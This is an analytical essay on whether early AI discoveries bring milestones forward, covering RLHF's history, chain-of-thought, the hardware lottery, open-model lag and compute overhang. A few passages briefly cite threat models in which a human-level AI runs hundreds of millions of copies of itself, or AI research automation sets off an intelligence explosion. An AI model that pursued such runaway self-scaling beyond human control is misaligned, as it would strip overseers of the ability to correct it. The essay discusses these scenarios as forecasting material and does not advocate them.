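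The later years also depend more on investors than they used to. Five large technology companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Only Microsoft covered its spending from operations, while the others drew on reserves or raised money. Unlike a company that pays for data centers out of profits, one that needs new lenders every few months can't ignore a bad month in the stock market.

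By November 25, 2026, an index of chip companies had fallen more than 43 percent from its June record, and the bonds of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, yielded almost 18 percent (CNA, *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74*, 2026). Shares recovered somewhat in the last days of the month. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52 percent expected at least one of the big AI spenders to announce a cut within six months.

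Spending plans have changed little so far. Microsoft trimmed its 2026 forecast, but Alphabet still expects a significant increase in 2027, and Nvidia raised its forecast of revenue growth for the 2028 fiscal year from about 70 to 75 percent during the sell-off. Share prices are a poor guide to how many chips companies will install next year, as DeepSeek had already shown. They may be a better guide to installations in 2028, because CoreWeave and companies like it will have to borrow before they can build.

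The fall shows that the hardware schedule can move without a new idea. Investors were reacting to debt, to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections, which they expected to slow data-center construction, and to the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who has since returned. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the data-center capacity due to open in the United States in 2028, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). At worst, this would leave training compute 30 percent below schedule, since older data centers would still be running. Milestones would then come about seven weeks late if software were unaffected and three months late if software followed compute. By the same arithmetic, ChatGPT brought milestones forward by three to six weeks.

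## Ideas that came before their hardware, and ideas found more than once

RLHF was more than five years old when ChatGPT made it famous. If early methods sit idle until bigger computers arrive, we should see this in the history of RLHF and of other ideas that took a long time to become useful. We do in places, but people were often waiting for something other than chips, and in a few cases suitable chips were already available.

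### RLHF, from a failed prototype to products

Christiano first wrote about the approach in 2015 and began working on it when he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using a program in place of human judges, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling. That first project, which did not involve language models, was surprisingly successful.

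Language was harder. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, another OpenAI researcher, helped Christiano build a prototype with LSTM language models, but it didn't look promising enough to scale up. Christiano had planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, and he later called that plan about 2.5 times too optimistic. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team, which completed its first RLHF project on language models in 2019. A follow-up under Christiano seemed ready for products, and Ryan Lowe came to lead the work of adding it to them.

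A shortage of chips explains only part of the two years between the prototype and the 2019 result. Irving's team had to build a lot of software for working with language models at scale, and the Transformer replaced the LSTM in that time. RLHF itself needs little compute. OpenAI reported in 2022 that applying it to the largest GPT-3 model took less than 2 percent of the compute used for pretraining. But RLHF needed a language model good enough to be worth improving, and such a model depended on other people's ideas as well as on compute. If somebody had invented the Transformer a year earlier, RLHF might well have worked on language a year earlier with the same chips. The fixed-hardware argument leaves out cases like this, where a method becomes useful as soon as someone finds another idea it depends on.

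The methods that Christiano hoped would follow RLHF fit the argument much better. They include debate, in which AI systems argue a question in front of a human judge, and decomposition, in which AI systems help with parts of a problem that is too hard for a person to judge as a whole. He expected interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was off by about two orders of magnitude. If he meant training compute, that is more than three years of growth at 4× a year. Anyone who had perfected debate in 2018 would have had no model capable enough to run it on, and others would have had years to find the method too.

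Christiano considered this the most compelling argument that his work had made little difference. Other people would have done RLHF anyway, so he could have waited and spent the time on approaches that work with small models. If the argument is right, any harm he did by speeding up AI was smaller, but so was the good he did for safety.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning step by step before it answers. It needs no new hardware or further training, so a user can discover it by experimenting with prompts. Conjecture claimed in 2023 that a small group around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, had known the technique for a few years before it spread. It argued that the delay "drastically slowed down progress", because laboratories began training models to reason in steps only once the technique was public.

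Christiano disagreed with nearly all of this. He doubted that the idea came from AI Dungeon. He thought researchers working on mathematics problems would try it naturally, and that people inside the laboratories had discussed it many times. In his view, it became popular around the time of PaLM, a very large Google model from 2022, because only then were models capable enough to use it well. He thought any delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive, and that any remaining effect came from investors scaling up later than they might have.

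The published tests mostly support him on timing. When Jason Wei and colleagues at Google described the method in January 2022, they found that it helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had existed since mid-2020, about a year and a half before the paper. So the delay that Conjecture complained of was probably real, though shorter than "a few years".

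It is harder to say whether the delay mattered. In 2023 Christiano questioned whether training models to reason in steps brought any significant gain, since ChatGPT and the coding systems of the time did not use it. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. A study summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* found that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. That makes Conjecture's side of the dispute look better than it did in 2023. Still, o1 came more than two and a half years after Wei's paper, and everyone in the field knew the technique during that time. If public knowledge took that long to turn into a product, it's hard to believe that an earlier announcement would have brought the product forward by the same amount.

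Neither side in this argument produced documents, and the evidence for Christiano's account is his recollection of private conversations. If he is right, people in several places thought of chain-of-thought prompting independently, as we would expect from the third premise of the wash-out argument.

### Backpropagation and the hardware lottery

Backpropagation works out how much each parameter in a neural network contributed to its errors, so that training can adjust them all. Nearly every current AI system depends on it. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, dates its invention to 1963 and its reinventions to 1976 and 1988. Researchers had most of the other parts of a modern image-recognition network by 1989, but most of the field took about two more decades to accept deep networks as a promising direction.

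Hooker, who was then at Google, blames much of this on the hardware. Ordinary processors of the period handled instructions one at a time and repeatedly fetched numbers from memory through a single narrow channel. Neural networks consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which suit a machine that does many small calculations at once. Researchers had argued for such machines since the early 1980s, and a few companies and universities built some, but most were better suited to the logic-based programs that dominated AI at the time. Custom chips cost too much to keep improving without a mass market.

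Video games eventually supplied that market. Manufacturers had developed graphics processors (GPUs) to draw images, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later another group solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

Hooker calls this the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her strongest example, backpropagation, is also a good example of a head start that came to nothing. Whoever found the method in 1963 was 13 years ahead of the next finder, but that didn't bring any milestone forward, because nobody could train a deep network in 1963 or in 1976. Later inventors even had to find the method again, since people have little reason to pass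 on a method they can't use.

However, this history gives less support to the idea of a fixed hardware schedule than it first seems to. The hardware the field lacked was already on sale to gamers. Part of the wait was for an idea rather than new hardware, because someone had to realize that a graphics chip could train a neural network. Deep learning would have arrived sooner if someone had realized this earlier, even if no more chips had been made.

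Researchers can also influence what hardware gets built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for hardware that doesn't exist yet, partly because the algorithms create a market for it. But Hooker reports that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and is profitable only if demand for it lasts more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for methods that have already succeeded.

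As a result, some ideas may never get hardware that suits them. Capsule networks, which were designed to cope better with objects seen from different angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, an alternative to the usual Transformer language model. If chips built for Transformers hold such alternatives back, the order of discoveries has a lasting effect, because the first success shapes the hardware on which people judge later ideas. Hooker admits that this is hard to show. Proving that hardware held capsule networks back would require building chips on which they might have succeeded.

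### Why nobody built GPT-2 in 2005

Backpropagation came before the hardware it needed, but for GPT-2 the hardware may have come first. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight collected four estimates of the compute used to train GPT-2, from 1.9 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and settled on 10^21. The fastest computer in the world in late 2005 was IBM's BlueGene/L, which the United States government used for nuclear weapons research. It could do 2.8 × 10^14 operations a second, and at that rate 10^21 operations would take 41 days.

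Forty-one days is a best case, because it assumes the machine ran at top speed. Large training runs seldom get more than a fraction of that, and at a quarter of it the run would have taken five and a half months. If experiments had also taken the same share of compute as they did at OpenAI in 2024, when final runs used only about a tenth of its research and development compute, the whole project would have occupied BlueGene/L for about four and a half years, longer than it held the title of fastest computer. That share may be too high for a small model, but some allowance for failed attempts is surely right, since nobody in 2005 knew how to train one.

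A reader of the essay also questioned whether anyone could have collected enough good text earlier. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from over 8 million documents, which its makers found through links on Reddit, and Reddit started only in 2005.

The essay's own explanation is that nobody knew it would be worth the trouble. When the United States decided in 1961 to go to the Moon, it understood the physics and knew what success would look like. People working on language models in 2000 didn't know how to improve them, what that would cost, or how good the result might be. They made progress in small steps, and cheaper compute sped this up by allowing more experiments. Promising results drew in more people and money, which led to more ideas. On this account, compute set the pace of discovery even though the largest machines were big enough all along, because progress depended on how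 much compute an ordinary researcher could use to test a hunch.

The essay uses a thought experiment to separate the idea from the compute. Survivors of a collapsed civilization have rebuilt the technology of 2005, and they remember only that 10^21 FLOP and a huge amount of text will give a useful text generator. The essay concludes that they would probably build one sooner than we did, though perhaps not with 2005 machines. If so, the most valuable thing a laboratory can give its rivals is proof that something works. On this view, keeping a model's details secret probably does little for safety while companies go on showing off what their models can do.

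### How often people find the same thing

Backpropagation had at least three inventors, by Hooker's count. Sociologists have long collected such cases. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including the calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Robert Merton reported in 1961 on 264 cases that he had studied with Elinor Barber. Mark Lemley, a law professor, argued in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012) that surveys of hundreds of important technologies show that separate teams invented almost every one at nearly the same time. He thought the exceptions often came from laboratory accidents.

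Lists of multiple discoveries are open to selection bias. Ogburn and Thomas counted 148 shared discoveries but couldn't say out of how many. Valuable inventions are also overrepresented, because they lead to patent suits and priority disputes that leave records of the losers. Lemley's surveys use a better method, starting from important inventions, but more people try to make important inventions than minor ones. The lists also mix near-ties with long gaps, so backpropagation would count as a multiple discovery even though 13 years separated its first two inventors.

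Merton thought the lists of multiple discoveries were too short. A scientist who reads that somebody else has published her result usually drops the work, and nobody records how close she was. He concluded that many discoveries credited to one person would have been made by others too if the first publication hadn't led them to stop.

Both complaints are about cases that leave no trace. The historian Derek de Solla Price suggested a way to estimate how many there are. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded pickers who each reach for one at random. Some apples get several hands and some get none. With an average of one hand per apple, the share of apples that get exactly n hands is e^(−1)/n!, and the results are much like Merton's figures.

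| Independent finders | Merton's cases | Random picking, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | no record | 368 |
| One | not counted | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five or more | 17 | 4 |

In this model, if one finder is removed, the chance that somebody else picks the same apple is 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent. That is good support for the premise that others would have found an idea, but it is far from certainty, and it doesn't show how soon they would have found it. The model fails in the bottom row, where discoveries made by five or more people were four times as common as random picking predicts, so some apples hang much lower than others. The chance of another finder is well above 63 percent for the low apples and must be lower than that for the high ones. Christiano was sure somebody would do RLHF, which makes it a low apple, but thought perhaps nobody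 would do his stranger theoretical work, which makes it a high one.

AI today also has far more researchers than most of the sciences on Merton's list ever had. This should raise the odds that someone finds an idea many of them would consider trying. It helps much less with an idea they all have the same reason to ignore, such as one that runs badly on GPUs.

### How long leads last now

The timing of releases from rival laboratories is a more recent test. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. DeepSeek followed 130 days later with R1, whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. The table lists this lag and others between a closed model and the open ones that followed it.

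Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on the day of its release and counts back to the first closed model that scored at least as high. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, instead measure how long it took for any open model to match a particular closed one on a set of tests chosen for the period.

| Closed model | Open model | Lag | Source |
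|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | Raschka |
| o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Raschka |

The two figures for o1-preview differ because Raschka's method gives an open model a lag of 130 days if it beats everything before o1-preview, even if it falls short of o1-preview itself. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, also found that R1 arrived within about four months but did not fully catch up.

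Cloutier and colleagues report that the time to catch up halves with each generation of models. That trend rests on three generations and depends on which closed model represents each. Had they timed the latest generation from GPT-5.2, the catch-up time would have been 6 months instead of 4.8. Epoch AI finds no such trend on its own index, where the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with three months before that. Chinese models, many of them open, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model was about half a year behind in cybersecurity.

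Measured by public releases, a lead in AI now lasts between two and nine months. Leads inside the laboratories are longer, because companies hold models back. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, a gap longer than most of the lags in the table.

None of these figures measures the head start relevant to the argument, because the laboratories that followed had already seen the leader's model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes three ways a laboratory with less compute can keep up: inventing its own methods, working out a rival's methods, and training on the answers of a rival's model. Only the first is independent discovery, and Epoch AI thinks it doesn't favor laboratories with less compute. Nearly all of the catching up in the table therefore reflects some copying, if copying includes knowing that something can be done.

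Biology gives the clearest example of how much that knowledge helps. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of its design built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 percent on a standard measure, against 90 for AlphaFold 2. Finding the method may have taken even less time for reasoning models. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, other laboratories spent most of the months they took on training runs and release decisions, and very little on working out the idea.

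Two weeks would also suggest that Anthropic was nearly there already. Cloutier and colleagues report that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. With that many people working on the idea, somebody would probably have found it within a year of o1 even if OpenAI had not. That is a guess, and it applies only to this idea. Researchers were publishing far fewer papers on the Transformer's main trick in 2014.

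Training on a rival's answers is the most disputed part of the copying. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, claimed there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, but he gave no details. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes a researcher, Tunstall, who can't be completely sure that R1 wasn't trained on OpenAI's answers, but thinks other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work show that DeepSeek's training method was probably good enough without them. OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users, so there was less to copy than with an ordinary chatbot.

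American companies have made their models harder to copy from, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that this could lengthen the Chinese lag to nine months, from between three and six. The increase would roughly measure how much copying had shortened the lag. But the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so if the lag does grow, it will be hard to separate the effects of the two changes.

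## Compute overhang: when an idea meets hardware that already exists

Whoever found backpropagation in 1963 had no computer that could train a deep network with it. The opposite can also happen, when companies already own chips that could run a far more capable system but nobody knows the method for doing so. This is a compute overhang, also known as a hardware or computing overhang. The missing method is then the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the pace, so finding it early can bring a milestone forward by the whole head start.

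In the earlier examples, a 12-month head start on a method worth 2× saved at most 3.3 months, because ordinary growth would have given the field the same doubling in those 3.3 months. The head start saves the full year only if a year of growth can't replace the method.

### Waiting for the method or for the machines

Suppose a milestone needs one method and a certain amount of hardware, and arrives as soon as both exist. Somebody finds the method in month 24, and others would have found it in month 36.

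| When the hardware is ready | Milestone without the early discovery | Milestone with it | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before month 24 | month 36 | month 24 | 12 months |
| Month 30 | month 36 | month 30 | 6 months |
| Month 48 | month 48 | month 48 | none |

The first row describes a method that works on chips companies already have. The last row describes one that needs a new generation of clusters, due to open in month 48 regardless of what anyone discovers. If companies instead ordered those clusters only after seeing the method work, an earlier discovery would also bring the order forward, and the head start would keep its full 12 months.

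The size of the gain also differs. Suppose the field has a million chips and adds 100,000 a month. A method that doubles the useful work of every installed chip is equivalent to adding a million chips on the first day. If the doubling works only in new clusters, and the first of them opens in two years, the method adds nothing for 24 months and then takes another ten to match that gain.

Finding the method earlier also means less spare hardware has accumulated. If the hardware in the first row was sufficient from month 0 and compute grows 4× a year, the field has 64 times the compute it needs by month 36 but only 16 times by month 24. Finding the method at month 24 instead of month 36 therefore brings the milestone forward a year, but with a quarter as much compute available at that point.

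People use the term loosely. *Taboo “compute overhang”* reports several definitions collected from friends, the most common being that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The post favors measuring an overhang by how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the older sense, in which people can divert large amounts of hardware to running an AI system once the software exists.

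Training an AI system takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* estimates that the compute used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. So even if the developer needed every available chip to train the system, there could be a huge surplus for running it. That surplus would make the system's arrival more abrupt but no earlier. The value of a head start depends on whether there is enough hardware to develop and train the system.

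### From 2010 to *Superintelligence*

The idea of compute overhang began as a reply to people who predicted AI from hardware trends. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes their argument that computers more powerful than the human brain will be cheap within several decades and the software will follow within another two decades, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

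In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg noted that critics mostly attack the second step. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. He suggested that AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to finish before they can plan the next ones. On this view, 10,000 people working for one year probably couldn't match 1,000 working for ten.

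If so, an early insight matters a good deal, because work on each later insight can also start sooner and the head start carries forward. The fourth premise of the wash-out argument is instead that researchers can take ideas from the common list in nearly any order.

Shulman and Sandberg argued that if hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need about as much compute as its makers can afford, and later growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the obstacle, hardware will already have improved past the necessary level, and the makers will immediately be able to run many copies, or very fast ones. They concluded that an early arrival would be fairly gradual and a late one sudden, and Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for an arrival that was both late and gradual. One of his remedies for a late, sudden arrival was to remove the software obstacles now,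 though he expected that to be very hard.

Salamon (2011) repeated the point about speed, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called the surplus a "computing overhang" and suggested that digital minds might run thousands or millions of times faster than human ones. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) put the idea into a formula, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* summarize:

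rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort people or machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware.

The same notes include a good objection. If hardware is cheap and useful, and can partly replace good software, developers should have been using lots of it long before their system reached human level. An overhang can last only if extra hardware does little without the missing method. A commenter suggested that the right method might be so different from the usual ones that it doesn't work at all until someone completes it, but admitted that the jump would then still need explaining.

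The objection is stronger now than it was in 2014. Memory is sold out years ahead and laboratories are bidding for chips, so probably few AI chips are idle. Any overhang would have to come from hardware that people use inefficiently. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the extreme case, in which AI systems that do AI research keep finding software improvements for existing chips, without waiting for factories to make more.

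### Cheap improvements to finished models

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) studied smaller gains of this sort in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published techniques that people apply to a model after its main training, such as better prompts, access to tools, and choosing the best of several answers. For each technique they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, which is the increase in training compute that would give the same improvement. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than twentyfold. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original run.

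At 4× a year, a fivefold increase equals 14 months of compute growth and a twentyfold increase equals 26 months. Someone who found one of these techniques a year earlier could have used it almost immediately on existing hardware. But each gain applies to particular tasks. A web browser may greatly help a model answer questions about recent events without helping it prove theorems, so these figures don't mean the whole field could have been two years further along.

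Reasoning training is a stronger candidate for a compute overhang because it helped with so many tasks. DeepSeek reported that turning its V3 model into R1 cost about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million to train V3. These figures exclude failed experiments, but even several times $294,000 would be small compared with what the leading laboratories had spent. The chips needed for the first reasoning models had existed for some time.

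It is harder to say how long the overhang lasted. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, two years before OpenAI released o1-preview. If GPT-4 was already good enough to learn long reasoning, a lab that knew the method then could have built reasoning models up to two years earlier on existing hardware. But V3 benefited from two more years of work on data and was in some ways a better starting point than GPT-4, so the true figure may be much lower.

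The surplus didn't last. OpenAI said it used about ten times as much compute to train o3, released in April 2025, as to train o1. Companies can increase compute for a new kind of training that fast while it is a small part of their budgets. Once it is a large part, further growth has to wait for new chips. An earlier discovery would therefore have brought the first reasoning models forward by nearly the full head start, and later ones by less.

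### New chess programs on old computers

Chess gives a cleaner measurement because anyone can run a modern program on an old machine and see how well it plays. Elo ratings measure the strength of players and programs from their wins and losses. Garry Kasparov's rating was about 2850 when IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997. Deep Blue used 30 processors and 480 special chess chips.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, with limits on how many positions it could examine. The program reached Kasparov's level with the computing power of a 100-megahertz 486, an ordinary desktop processor from 1994. The post estimates the overhang at about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute.

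*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), by the same author, repeated the work but measured Stockfish's speed on old processors directly instead of inferring it from general speed ratings. The revised estimate was that Stockfish could play at Kasparov's level on 1997 hardware. Programs available at the time didn't reach that level on ordinary computers until about 2006, a gap of about nine years.

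The second post's figures may point to a larger gap. It lists a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 as examining 6,200 positions a second, or 1.1 million in three minutes, a normal average for a tournament move. The post's table gives Stockfish a rating of about 3200 with that many positions. Ratings from matches between programs may not carry over exactly to human players, and the post warns of errors of a factor of a few for older machines. Ten years is therefore a rough figure, and probably too low.

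Stockfish gained less and less from more hardware. Halving its search from 17.5 million positions a move lowered its rating by only 14 points, while halving it from 8,500 lowered it by 335. Even a very good method works badly on a slow enough machine, and according to the first post, the overhang shrank on computers from the 386 era of the late 1980s.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the reverse experiment, in which an old program, Rebel 6, ran on a modern computer and lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish. Chess methods had plainly improved a great deal, but because Rebel 6 lost every game, the result doesn't show how much more hardware it would need to catch up.

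An inventor in 1994 probably could have done less than the chess results suggest. Stockfish's developers test changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on a 486, so a computer that could run the program may not have been fast enough to develop it. Programs based on neural networks, which are closer to today's AI, also did worse on slow machines. Leela Chess Zero needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000, and a large network might not fit in an old computer's memory.

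### Slower now, faster later

Christiano used the word "overhang" to make a nearly opposite argument, that holding an idea back makes later progress faster. The invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a second milestone needs the same method plus hardware that arrives in month 60. If the field finds the method in month 36, the milestones come 24 months apart. If somebody finds it in month 24, they come 36 months apart, because the second still arrives in month 60. The earlier discovery moves a year from before the first milestone to the gap between the two.

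He argued that holding RLHF back would create an overhang, more of unused ability in existing models than of unused chips. People would keep underestimating AI, then change course abruptly when they realized their mistake.

Conjecture replied that there is no clear distinction between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability, so closing an overhang is itself acceleration. Shah answered that this was Christiano's point, since a smaller overhang is a benefit of the discovery to weigh against its harms. In the example, Conjecture is right about the first milestone and Christiano is right about the second. But Conjecture also argued that nobody knows which capabilities are safe in which models. If the first milestone is the dangerous one, the extra year after it does not help.

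Another participant in the discussion proposed that closing an overhang is clearly good if somebody is almost certain to close it anyway and closing it early doesn't lead to extra investment or new insights. He imagined a button that does half of the remaining research instantly and then halts all research for as long as that half would have taken. At the other extreme, closing the overhang is the only step left before powerful AI, so powerful AI arrives at once.

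ChatGPT failed the second condition, though perhaps only narrowly. By the earlier calculation, the money it attracted brought milestones forward by three to six weeks.

Some people have taken the argument much further than Christiano did. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes the view that developers should advance AI as quickly as possible, so that the smartest systems always need a large share of the world's compute and no breakthrough can suddenly make it possible to run thousands of them. It argues that racing would be suicidal while nobody is close to knowing how to align such systems.

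### GPT-3 in 2010

In Christiano's thought experiment, building GPT-3 in 2010 left the world five years ahead by 2018. He thought the world would probably have been better off, with more time to respond and more good safety research.

The hardware to train GPT-3 barely existed in 2010. The model has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Jaguar, an American machine that was the world's fastest for most of 2010, had a peak speed of 2.3 × 10^15 operations a second and would have needed a little over four years. China's Tianhe-1A, which overtook it that November, would have needed about two years at its peak speed and nearly four at its speed on the standard benchmark.

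Training can use less precise arithmetic than these speeds assume, which might halve the time, but large runs rarely get near peak speed, so four years is a fair guess. Someone who also knew Chinchilla scaling could have finished much sooner. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it gives a 3.7× gain for a run somewhat smaller than GPT-3's and 18× for a somewhat larger one, which would cut four years to between three months and about a year. So there may have been an overhang in 2010, but only for someone who knew several later ideas and had sole use of the world's fastest computer.

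The same arithmetic supports Christiano's guess that progress would then have slowed. Anyone wanting a model ten times larger would have had to wait for faster machines. By late 2018 the fastest machine, Summit, could have trained GPT-3 in about 25 days at benchmark speed, so a model well beyond GPT-3 would have been practical around the date he gave.

A researcher at AI Impacts was more cautious about the general claim that fast progress now means slower progress later. In preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies, the group had found that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of later progress, though the researcher warned that the dataset was small and the statistics not rigorous. A run that already needed years on the world's largest computer also seems to be a special case, because the next step could hardly have come at the usual pace.

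If GPT-3 had arrived in 2010, by Christiano's numbers, the world would have had ten fewer years before it and five more between it and powerful AI. That is an even trade if a year with GPT-3 is worth two years without it. He thought it was worth more, since safety researchers could then study real systems. Conjecture agreed that progress had once been harmless and became harmful around GPT-2 or GPT-3, but doubted that publicity would have helped, because greater awareness of AI risk has arguably led some people to push capabilities harder. It also thought that language models were a historical accident and one of the worse kinds of AI for safety. If so, the field would have settled on them ten years sooner.

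### Overhang in other technologies

If slowing a technology leads to faster progress later, the pattern should have appeared in technologies other than AI. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search for it in several hundred graphs, from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies. An example had to show a steady trend, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the trend as people took advantage of inputs that had improved during the pause.

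The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 with the war, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Jet engines became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years, then stalled again without quite returning to the old trend. Few people were spending much money on record-breaking cars, so people might have adopted the jet sooner for a more important technology.

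The graph that looked most like an overhang was for optical cables, where progress paused and then caught up completely. AI Impacts excluded it because the pause came from the technology itself. Engineers needed three changes at once to reach the next generation of cable, while most earlier generations had needed one. Excluding it makes sense for studying a government ban, but a pause that lasts until someone finds the missing design is the case that matters for an early idea. So AI Impacts' search is better evidence about imposed pauses than about head starts.

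AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up growth is rare after a ban. Governments seldom lift restrictions completely, and investors and students move to other fields. Demand for the inputs to the banned activity may also fall. Racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engines kept improving without them, but AI companies are among the main customers for advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would probably invest less, and less hardware would be available when the ban ended.

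### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have since paused some of their own training. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped part of the reinforcement learning for its newest models for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses were too short to test the idea. At 4× a year, compute grows by only about 5 percent in two weeks. Frontier capability rises by about 0.55 units a year on Ho and colleagues' scale, or about 0.02 units in two weeks, and catch-up growth of that size would be too small to detect in public scores. The companies also stopped only some of their work and could move chips and researchers to the rest.

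In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A long pause of that kind would be more informative, but a burst of good models afterwards wouldn't be enough to demonstrate an overhang. The company might be releasing work it had finished before the pause, or using methods its rivals had published in the meantime. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how much compute OpenAI had before and after the pause, and how much of it went into the new models.

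## Whether the order of discoveries matters for safety

Even if the strong form of the wash-out argument is right, and powerful AI will arrive on the same day whatever anyone discovers this year, an early idea could still affect how dangerous its arrival is. Researchers would have had more time to study some methods and less to study others, and companies might have settled on different designs.

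### Differential technological development

Some people want to choose the order of discoveries through differential technological development, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and slowing down those that endanger them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, who used it again in *Superintelligence* to ask how the risks of advanced AI depend on its timing relative to other technologies. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for governments and research funders. They advise looking across a portfolio of technologies for chances to reduce a specific risk by changing which come first.

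Sandberg, one of the co-authors, gives examples of protective technologies in a later chapter of his own, *Differential Technology Development*. Some modify the dangerous technology, as coded locks on nuclear weapons do. Others reduce its harm, as seat belts do, or replace it, as solar power replaces coal.

Sandberg starts from Bostrom's conjecture that unless science and technology effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture extends the premise that somebody else would have found the idea to a scale of centuries. If it holds, nobody can keep a dangerous technology away forever, but people can affect what else exists when it arrives. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, he writes, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the New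 World.

To use this approach, people have to recognize which technologies are dangerous and be able to change their timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg gives an example in which Soviet military censors didn't recognize the danger of Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, and let him publish it. American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks general-purpose technologies are especially hard to judge because their good and bad effects are so mixed. RLHF has this problem, since it makes a model both more obedient and more useful.

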